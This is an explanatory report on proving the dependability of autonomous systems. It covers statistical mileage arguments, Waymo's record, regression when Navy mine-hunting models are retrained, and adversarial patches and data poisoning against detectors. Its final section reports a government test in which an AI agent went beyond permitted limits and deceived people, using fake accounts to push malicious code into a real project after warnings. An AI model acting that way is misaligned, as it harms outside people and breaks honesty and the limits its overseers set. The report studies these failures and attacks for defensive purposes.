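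Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only part of her prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the lowest final confidence. When there have been no failures, this distribution puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above the highest acceptable failure rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.

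Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND example. The highest acceptable rate *p* is the human one, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal *g* is 100 times lower. After *n* miles without a death, to a close approximation,

final odds = initial odds × e^(*n*(*p* − *g*))

An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, she needs to multiply those odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs to multiply his odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

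The first assessor held most of her final confidence before the car was driven, and if her initial 90% is unjustified, the calculation will not correct it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this initial confidence on a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by established methods. Dong and colleagues offer their estimate as another source, but using it would also bring its doubtful labels and profile into the calculation.

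The method also becomes stricter once failures occur. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

It can also deal with a change of location. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants the same 95% confidence in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further driving. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles there, and if she is 80% sure, it needs 170 million.

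The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the first city took from scratch because the assessor began the first test with 90% confidence in the engineering goal. For the second city, she believes only that it is probably no worse than the first. A company could avoid the extra driving by making a new case for the goal in the second city.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a milder change, from winter to summer driving in one city. It assumes that difficult conditions made up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and that the assessor was 90% sure summer was no worse. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter evidence helped less and less.

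That exchange rate comes from invented inputs, but it is a better guide than discarding the old evidence or counting all of it. It applies only if the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones. The navy that moves its vehicle into silty water has good reason to believe the new conditions are harder, so it cannot use its old record in this way.

The level of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. When the monitor had not failed, it made no difference whether the records could distinguish the two. After one failure, however, an analysis that took account of the type of failure required, in one case, about 1,000 times as much further operation to restore confidence as one that ignored it. With weaker starting evidence, no amount of further operation was enough to restore confidence.

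The lesson is easy to apply, because an operator can record whether the underwater vehicle missed a pipe or detected one that was not there. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment. They also cite *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which argues that tests based on selected traffic scenarios need better rules for when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk.

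### Two hundred million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has far more evidence than any developer had when RAND made its calculations. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Over the first 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

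Crash reports are consistent with this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies of automated driving systems. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause two or three deaths in 200 million miles, so even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, we would have just under 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Injuries provide ample data for a comparison, since the same source gives a 2018 rate of 78 per 100 million miles, or about 156 over the same distance.

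Dependability specialists still dispute what the mileage shows. In *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security* (Steiner, 2026), a talk to a working group of such specialists, Wilfried Steiner of the electronics company TTTech objected to a neurosurgeon's description of Waymo's results as a public health breakthrough. He said that an unknown number of people help the cars remotely, that the cars drive slowly in favourable conditions, and that 100 million miles is probably not enough. He would rather know how many unusual situations the cars met and how they responded.

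In the mailing list thread, Koopman (2025) added that each software update may invalidate earlier experience. He also warned that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their systems look good.

The objection about easy conditions is weaker than it sounds, because the insurance studies compared Waymo with drivers in the same postal areas and the study of 7.1 million miles adjusted for road type. The evidence that the cars injure fewer people where they now operate is strong despite Steiner's objections. Those objections matter more when someone uses the mileage as evidence for another place or another version of the software.

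Remote help is harder to dismiss. Waymo's record reflects how the cars and their human assistants perform together, just as the Tempe car's record reflected both the car and its operator. An army that used the same software where the enemy jams radio links would be using a different system. To judge how much of the record still applied, it would need to know how often the cars request help and what they do when they can't get it.

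Crash rates also measure only part of dependability. In December 2025, a single power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck in the streets at once. A stuck car may add nothing to the injury figures, but it has failed to deliver its passenger. Supply trucks that failed in this way could keep an excellent safety record without delivering any supplies.

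## Mine-hunting underwater drones: retraining as maintenance

Test evidence for a trained model applies only to the version tested, and the US Navy now aims to replace versions of its mine-hunting models within days. Its underwater drones use these models to pick out possible mines in sonar images. In 2022, the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) started Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), through which the Navy acquired tools for retraining the models and sending new versions to the drones.

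### From six months to six days

Side-scan sonar builds a picture of the seabed from echoes. A solid object usually appears as a bright patch with a shadow behind it. Sailors used to search these pictures themselves, telling mines from fish traps. Models on the drones now do most of this work, and sailors review the images they receive. In a 2024 Bloomberg article republished by gCaptain, DIU officials said the project had helped halve the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and finished two days sooner.

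The models need frequent retraining because a mine on sand looks different from one among rocks or debris. One official pointed out that the Red Sea seabed looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. This kind of distribution shift can also affect a robot that inspects pipelines, but a navy has opponents who deliberately change their mines and tactics.

Before AMMO, the Navy tied software updates to hardware maintenance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026). Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* adds that the Navy had found it hard to monitor deployed models. Domino and Fiddler AI are two of the five companies that supplied AMMO's tools. Developers can now look for failures in results from the field, train a new model on recent sonar data, convert it to a format that the drone's computer can run, and transmit it when the drone surfaces.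 At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected data, retrained its models and sent them back to operators.

Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the exercise showed a 97% cut in update time, from six months to a few days. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* says that deployment alone fell from six months to six days, and retraining from 12 months to six days. If the two steps run in sequence, a full update went from 18 months to 12 days. Domino has a product to sell, but the Marine Corps major leading the project for DIU also told Bloomberg that deployment had fallen from six months to less than a week. There appear to be no public figures for how many mines the updated models found or missed, or for how much of the update time was spent on testing.

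The project has grown quickly. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award that widened it beyond mines. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that the Navy gave Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, after President Trump said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The Navy had not commented when the article appeared. Other suppliers are taking the same approach. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes a "rapidly retrainable" sonar system for finding submarines, which the Navy tested that summer.

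### A repair that changes the design

When a mechanic replaces a seized brake calliper with an identical one, the vehicle is back at its design standard. The bench tests, trials and service record of that design still apply, so only the mechanic's work needs checking.

Like ordinary maintenance, retraining is needed when the equipment no longer does its job, but nothing has worn out. The model hasn't changed since the Navy approved it, and retraining replaces it with a different design. Evidence about the drone's hull, battery and sonar still applies, but evidence about the old model's detection rate applies only if someone can argue that the new model behaves the same way on the same inputs. With ordinary software, engineers can list the lines they changed and trace which functions use them. Retraining can alter every parameter at once, so the argument has to rest mostly on comparing the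 two models' outputs. A drone that got a new model every six days would have about 60 different designs in a year.

The availability formula shows why the Navy values speed anyway. Suppose that a new kind of mine appears every 180 days and that the model is unfit for its job until the next update. If an update takes six days, the drone has a suitable model for 174 days out of 180, or 97% of the time. If it takes six months, the model never catches up. An outdated model is harder to notice than a breakdown such as a truck's seized brakes, though, because the drone keeps surveying and may report a clear seabed.

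### Forty new errors

Suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 sonar contacts (objects that might be mines) and its replacement correctly labels 930 of them. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but this does not show which labels changed.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
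| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 errors and introduces 40. Researchers call this loss of correct answers regression, and each newly introduced error a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the number of cases the old model got right, here 900, which gives 4.4%. A contract that limits regression has to specify which rate applies.

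If the 40 errors are scattered, they may not matter much, since the new version makes fewer errors overall. But if they all involve one kind of mine, the fleet has become worse at finding that kind even though its average score has improved. Crews who had learned to trust the drones to find those mines would get no warning of the change.

Malware detection is a useful parallel because there, too, an opponent keeps adapting. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors in stages as new programs appeared. After updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. The paper distinguishes these new errors, called negative flips, from forgetting, which is the net loss of accuracy on old data. Forgetting equals negative flips minus corrected errors. In the sonar example, it is 40 −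 70 = −30, so a test for forgetting would not reveal the 40 negative flips. Such errors matter because criminals reuse old malware with small changes, and an enemy can likewise lay old mines.

### Experiments on updates

When a navy teaches a model to recognise a new kind of mine, it may be adding a category. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding categories by training one network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then a larger network on all 1,000. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, yet 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong. When the new network was the same size as the old one, the error rate rose to 28.40% and 9.15% of the images went from right to wrong.

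They attribute this partly to crowding, because extra categories leave less room between neighbouring ones. In a small demonstration, adding a dog category interfered with the network's learning of cats.

Their method raises the new categories' scores during training, which forces the network to learn the old categories more firmly. They remove this increase before use. They also penalise the network for departing from the outputs of two other models, the old one and a separately trained new one, especially where those models were right. With the larger network, the method cut negative flips from 6.14% to 3.49% and the overall error rate from 26.38% to 25.50%. A rival method, which trains one network to imitate eight new networks and the old one, had a lower overall error rate (24.36%) but more negative flips (4.27%). Engineers may therefore have to choose between a lower overall error rate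 and fewer negative flips.

Ghiani and colleagues also penalised changes to correct answers, and cut regression by up to half. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of negative flips even when developers retrain on old and new data together, and proposes blending the parameters of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which sets a maximum rate of negative flips as a condition of training.

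None of these experiments used sonar, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AMMO's models do. The ImageNet figures may also be high, because Ricci and colleagues trained those networks from scratch, which tends to produce the most flips. The experiments do show that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has kept its old abilities. An update can also leave a label correct but make that label easier for an opponent to change, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out.

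### Spares, mechanics and sonar images

A drone with a learned component needs sonar images and people who can label them, as well as spares and mechanics, and the risk register should include a shortage of either images or labellers. The six-day retraining time assumes that the images already exist. If a navy needs three months to obtain images of a new mine, the update takes three months and six days. This delay is equivalent to the utility vehicle's wait for spares.

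Public data are very scarce. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 1,170 sonar images, of which only 304 contain labelled objects. Those 304 images show 668 objects, 437 of which look like mines. Navies presumably hold much more data, but none can have many pictures of a mine it has just discovered. Simulated images may help, since Kwon and colleagues got their best results in sorting objects into three classes after adding some. But more training is not always better. When they gave strong general-purpose vision models extra training on sonar images, performance fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

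Testing also needs labelled images. Kwon and colleagues tested their mine detector on 86 small patches of sonar image. If an old model and its replacement both labelled all 86 correctly, the zero-failure formula would show with 95% confidence only that the replacement mislabels fewer than about 3.4% of the cases the old model gets right. A replacement that mislabelled 1% of them would still have about a 42% chance of labelling all 86 correctly.

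If sailors label only the images that the current model selects, the mines it misses never become training examples, and the next version may miss them too. Labelling a random sample of the other images would be slow but would expose some of these misses.

The support plan must also cover monitoring, because someone has to notice that conditions have changed before the model can be retrained. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou et al., 2024) describes a method that inserts simulated objects into the images a drone is collecting and counts how many the drone's model finds. This takes between half a second and a minute per image, so the drone can map where its detection is poor and search those areas again before the mission ends. In a simulated mission, the model did worse over marine growth than over flat seabed. The method is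 practical at sea because it needs no labels. But it measures detection only for shapes that engineers have simulated, so it would give little warning that the model could miss an unfamiliar mine.

Drones that surface at different times will run different models, so version control has to cover the whole fleet. Each incident report needs to record the model's version, or nobody will know which one missed a mine. Engineers should also test the converted model that runs on the drone, in case the conversion changed its outputs. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (2020) updated a model much more often, retraining it every ten images during simulated missions with equal numbers of old and new images. If real drones did this separately, each would soon run a different, untested model.

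Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is the form of model maintenance closest to a conventional repair. It restores a known design, and the evidence for that design applies again if conditions have not changed. It also restores the old weaknesses, so a navy that rolled back to regain the ability to detect one kind of mine could lose the ability to detect another.

A drone could instead carry both versions and report every contact that either one recognised. If all 1,000 contacts in the table were mines, it would miss 30, compared with 70 for the new version alone. Sailors would then have to check the false alarms from both.

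Using the old version only for doubtful cases would save work, but those cases are hard to identify. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models, sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three examples, the better of two warning signals caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly, so only one example had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, and no signal was best for every task and update.

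### Update now or test first

Slow re-approval is itself a risk because it could cancel out everything the Navy gained from faster retraining. Domino says that AMMO met strict accreditation and classification requirements. Approval to handle classified data is necessary, but it does not show that a new model still finds old mines.

The Navy's own targets favour speed. According to Domino, a strategy that the acting Navy secretary signed in July 2026 introduces "Mean Time to Effect", the time from raw sensor data to an operational result. On that measure alone, testing counts only as delay, and a model could score well even if it had lost an old ability.

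How much testing is worthwhile depends partly on how common the new threat is. Suppose the current model finds 90% of familiar mines but only 50% of a new type, and an update finds 90% of the new type. The update should still find 90% of familiar mines, but the Navy can't know whether that figure has dropped to 70% until it has tested the update fully.

| Share of all mines found | New type is 30% of mines | New type is 5% of mines |
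|---|---|---|
| Current model | 78% | 88% |
| Update, if sound | 90% | 90% |
| Update, if it has regressed | 76% | 71% |

When the new type is common, a sound update gains 12 percentage points and a bad one loses two, so a navy clearing a strait full of new mines would have good reason to release the update before testing it. When the new type is rare, a sound update gains only two points and a bad one loses 17, so the tests should come first. These figures are invented, and a real decision would also depend on how likely regression is and how much damage each missed mine could do.

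Testing need not delay retraining much, because comparing two models on stored images is much quicker than going back to sea. The Navy could agree limits with its suppliers in advance, such as the new version getting wrong no more than 1% of the contacts that the old version got right. By the zero-failure formula, 299 such contacts without a negative flip would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. The Navy would need that many for each kind of mine the limit covered, which makes the shortage of labelled images a serious problem.

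Stored images also come from past conditions, and developers who test 60 versions a year on the same set will gradually fit their models to it. The Navy could withhold some test images from developers. It could also send each update to a few drones first, so that a regression not caught in testing would not affect the whole fleet at once.

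## Image detectors under deliberate deception

An enemy can deceive a trained detector without using a new kind of mine. In a trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, US Marines reportedly got past a detector using a cardboard box and a fir tree.

### Eight Marines and a robot

The trial was part of Squad X, a programme to give infantry squads AI that would warn them of approaching people, among other things. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a box, giggling, and one held a tree in front of him.

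Phil Root, a DARPA official, gave this account to the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre in an interview for Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the fullest openly available version. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that the programme ran a field test with Marines in California. No public test report appears to give the detector's design, its settings or its score on people walking normally, so the story rests on one official's recollection. Scharre warned that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023.

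The sample is also small. All eight approaches went undetected, but by the zero-failure formula this gives 95% confidence only that the detector would catch fewer than 31% of such approaches. That limit would be higher if the two Marines under one box were counted as a single attempt.

The Marines deliberately caused a distribution shift. After six days in front of the detector, they knew what it had learned from, and they behaved differently. They did not need access to its software.

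### Printed patterns

In most published studies, researchers use a computer to design a pattern that lowers a detector's confidence, then print and photograph it. They call the pattern an adversarial patch if it covers a limited area.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns on real cars seen from above. They put one pattern, the size of a large poster, on the roof and others around the car. The cameras were on a building about 40 metres high and on a drone at about 60 metres. In the street below the building, the roof pattern cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. The patterns around the car cut it to 43% for one car and 75% for another. In a car park seen from the drone, the roof pattern cut it to between 21% and 75%, depending on the car and the light.

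Whether lower confidence causes a detector to miss a car depends on its threshold. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car, but one with a threshold of 0.2 still reports it. The outdoor results come with a citation to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than they look.

In Woo and Lee's simulation, the roof pattern cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%, so nearly three-quarters of the drop came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar. The simulation was also a poor guide to the best layout. The patterns around the car worked best in the simulation but did worse outdoors, probably because they depend on exact placement.

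Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had even less success with real prints. They put a decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to represent a camera high overhead. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range of heights they simulated, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. The decal's only success came at closer range. The 21 failures give 95% confidence that the decal works less than 13.3% of the time at the simulated heights, which does not rule out the 12.1% calculated in simulation.

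Their simulations suggest how quickly the effect fades. These results are for a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, applied to images of vehicles taken from almost directly above.

| Height of camera | Success rate of the decal |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 4% |

From higher up, the camera blurs the fine detail that the pattern depends on. Success also depended on viewing angle, falling across all heights from 29% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 images, all 24 worked, but an enemy painting a truck cannot know exactly which picture a drone will take. A single decal meant for every vehicle worked in only ten of the images.

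Covering the whole vehicle may work better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against several types of detector in tests on a camouflaged 1:18 scale model, seen from various angles and distances. These rates were lower than in simulation.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pattern of this kind for clothing. In digital tests, the detector it was designed to fool missed the wearer 93% of the time, but another detector missed the wearer only 40% of the time. A second pattern, designed against a different detector, made one newer model miss the wearer only 14% of the time. The researchers also filmed someone in the printed clothes from a drone and report that the effect survived changes of pose and distance.

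These results vary too widely for an engineer to take a success rate from the literature and enter it in a risk register. DARPA considers the operational risk largely unknown because researchers have mostly tested these attacks in conditions far more controlled than those on a battlefield.

### Corrupted training data

An enemy can also attack a detector through its training data. In data poisoning, the enemy plants altered examples in that data so that the model makes a chosen mistake when a particular trigger, such as a printed patch on a tank, appears in an image.

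In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a data-poisoning attack on a detector trained with a small collection of vehicle images. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial share of the data, so they doubted how practical it would be. They also found that existing methods detected the altered images poorly. Their own method did better, but they want larger military datasets before drawing firm conclusions.

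A poisoned model can score well on ordinary test images because none of them contains the trigger. A good test result is therefore no evidence that the training data were clean. A dependability case would need records of where the training images came from and who could have changed them, much as it might need records of who made a critical bolt.

Because an attacker must corrupt a substantial share of the training images, large collections are better protected than small ones. A tenth of the public sonar collection of 304 labelled images is only 30 images. When a navy retrains its models on images from the field, its enemy can also influence the training data by affecting what the drones photograph, although sailors still choose the labels.

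### A frequency the enemy can choose

How often an enemy tries to deceive an image detector depends on what the enemy decides to do, and a successful deception encourages the enemy to repeat it. This makes the rate of deception harder to predict from past use than the rate at which dirt gets into brakes. That rate depends on roads and weather, so engineers can estimate it from past use and expect it to be similar next year.

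Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles on average but only 20% in smoke, and smoke appears in 1% of the test images. In the other 99% it must find about 95.8%, because 0.99 × 0.958 + 0.01 × 0.20 ≈ 0.95. An enemy with smoke generators can make smoke more common than it was in the test images, which would lower the average detection rate.

| Share of encounters with smoke | Vehicles found |
|---|---|
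| 1%, as in the tests | 95% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 20% |

The detector is the same in every row. On average, it misses one vehicle in 20, but in an attack under smoke it would miss four in five. A random sample of 300 test images would include about three with smoke, so missing all three would lower the overall score by only one percentage point.

The same sum applied to the underwater vehicle, where silt changed the share of inputs in each cell. But an enemy can use smoke more often because it defeats the network, whereas silt occurs regardless of its effect. If an enemy could create any condition freely, the relevant figure would be the error rate in the worst cell, not the average. Real enemies have limited smoke and cannot be everywhere, so the true error rate usually lies between the average and the worst-cell rate.

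This can change which detector to buy. A competing detector that finds 85% of vehicles in all conditions looks worse on average, but is the better choice once the enemy can produce smoke in more than about 14% of encounters.

An enemy can also invalidate calculations that multiply probabilities. The underwater vehicle's fault tree allows the network to mislabel an object on 20 missions in 100, because the acoustic guidance would fail on only one of those 20. An enemy who disrupts the guidance whenever the network is likely to be wrong could make the guidance fail on all 20.

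For deception, a risk register could record how well the detector works under deceptive conditions, what the enemy would need to create those conditions, and how soon anyone would notice. It should not record deception as a single frequency.

### Looking for ways in

*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) offers a way to search for such conditions. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. He points out that every technology an autonomous system relies on, such as computer vision or route planning, has an attack surface, meaning inputs that someone could attack. He distinguishes four kinds of attack, which might affect a driverless supply truck as follows.

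| Kind of attack | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, which denies information | Smoke or glare in front of the cameras | The truck slows or stops |
| Spoofing, which supplies misleading inputs | A decoy that looks like an obstacle | The truck takes a needless detour |
| Hacking, which gives unauthorised control | Someone replaces the detector's software during an update | Every truck that installs the update makes errors |
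| "Mugging", which threatens physical harm | People stand in the road because they know the truck will stop | The truck is stuck, though everything works |

Engineers can check each of the truck's inputs against each kind of attack. This resembles the hazard study on the underwater vehicle, except that engineers also ask who could cause the problem. Corrupted training data falls between two rows because it is a misleading input, but someone supplies it long before the mission and its effects resemble those of hacking.

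Mugging is easy to overlook because it exploits correct behaviour. It also makes security part of the safety trade-off, because a truck that stops more readily for people is easier to trap.

A list of inputs can still miss attacks that combine several of them. *Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications* (Bates and Akram, 2020) starts instead from an enemy's goals in attacking military supply vehicles in a desert. An enemy who wants to delay a convoy may not care whether smoke, a decoy or a crowd causes the delay, so protecting the cameras alone might achieve little.

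Tate also writes that, for dependability, the environment "might as well be an adversary". Treating it as one is a good way to find weaknesses, because mud on a lens and paint on a lens can cause the same failure. It is less useful for estimating how often failures will occur, because mud, unlike an adversary, does not adapt to countermeasures.

Adelizzi and Koretsky (2019), in *Countering Unmanned Vehicles*, note that many attacks on uncrewed vehicles work better when the attacker has detailed intelligence about how the vehicles function. An enemy could get this intelligence from a captured truck.

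### Sharing findings between two analyses

Dependability engineers know where a detector is weak, while security analysts know what an enemy can do. In the smoke example, the engineers might rank the weakness low because smoke was rare in their images. The analysts might know that the enemy has smoke generators but not that this detector performs poorly in smoke. Someone has to combine the two facts to see that the risk is serious.

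*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), a University of York thesis, proposes keeping safety and security as separate disciplines, with agreed synchronisation points where specialists exchange the information they need. The approach was of some use in Johnson's case studies, but these evaluated it only partially. The same arrangement could work for dependability and security. Engineers and analysts might meet before each model update, after new intelligence about the enemy, and whenever unexplained failures cluster.

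The analysts and engineers would share information with each other. If the analysts proposed stopping the truck whenever its camera and lidar disagreed, the engineers could work out how many missions would be lost to false alarms. Keeping the documents separate also helps with secrecy, because a list of conditions in which a detector fails would be very useful to an enemy. The dependability case could refer to a restricted security analysis without reproducing it.

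The alternative is to merge all the properties into one score. In *DPN*, Guo and Zeller (2019) of Siemens rate each property of a design from 0 to 1, multiply each rating by a weight and add the results. Their example weights run from 100 for safety down to 0.01 for security, so a perfect design scores 111.11 and one that is perfect except for totally unacceptable security scores 111.10. They expect engineers to choose weights that suit the project and to read each digit separately, so they can still see the zero for security. But adding the ratings assumes that reliability is worth as much when security fails, and the detector in smoke shows that it may not be.

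### Old tricks and new defences

Armed forces have long used camouflage and decoys. In 1917 the Royal Navy began painting ships in high-contrast "dazzle" patterns to confuse U-boat crews. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes similar patterns on Russian trucks, apparently meant to confuse Ukrainian drones.

Nobody has shown that the paint works. TWZ notes that it makes the trucks more obvious to people, may not affect infrared cameras, and could become a feature that drones learn to target. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to be useful only briefly. On the website of Saab, which makes camouflage, the German researcher Alexander Schwegmann warns that AI is shifting the advantage back to detection because it learns recurring features.

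Deception is old, and particular tricks stop working over time. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, whereas one sentry may question a moving box that another ignores. An enemy who captures a copy can also rehearse against it in private.

Defences exist, but most need more testing. Woo and Lee suggest looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles and comparing successive video frames. Shrestha and colleagues warn that any trial of a defence should include an ordinary decal the same size as the special pattern. Otherwise, the defence may get credit for removing an effect that the special pattern did not cause. Adding an infrared camera should help against ordinary paint, but *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single printed pattern designed to work against both visible-light and infrared detectors, though its effect depends on distance, angle and size. A second sensor therefore makes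 deception harder but does not guarantee that the two sensors fail independently.

DARPA has started a programme called SABER to attack military AI before an enemy does. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the programme's test team will have to consider effects on several sensors, including a ground vehicle's cameras and lidar. The programme's manager told DARPA that nobody yet has a well-developed way to assess how vulnerable fielded systems are to such attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for part of the work.

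Retraining is the most obvious defence, and its value depends on speed. Suppose an enemy repaints all its trucks every 30 days, and each new pattern cuts detection from 95.8% to 20% until the army updates its detectors. If the army notices at once and takes six days to update, it finds 81% of the trucks on average. If it takes nine days to notice and six more to update, it finds 58%. Noticing may well be the slower step, because trucks the detectors miss do not appear in the records.

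## A general-purpose AI agent in a 2026 government test

Deception can come from an AI agent as well as from an enemy. In July 2026 an agent used fake accounts to try to get malicious code into a real software project, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The agent ran on a large language model, a kind of AI trained on huge amounts of text. An agent can also operate other software, so it can search the internet, write programs and send messages over many steps without a person directing each one. A headquarters might have such an agent draft a convoy's plan, order spares or advise a commander on which vehicles to send, though the agent would not steer the utility vehicle. These jobs affect dependability because a broken vehicle has to wait for its spares. The evidence here comes from cybersecurity tests, so anyone applying it to military planning or logistics has to argue that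 it carries over.

### Nineteen actions nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 test runs with seven models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, in order to measure the models' full abilities.

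In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a public project whose maintainer was not connected with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. Another developer warned that the code was malicious, but the agent kept going until it reached the run's length limit. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

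UK AISI accepts that its own choices contributed to the agents' unsanctioned behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended solution off limits. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

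According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It judged the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library during a different test. After these and similar incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

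### Telling the agent that its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had simply misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. AISI's full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this by replaying the incident.

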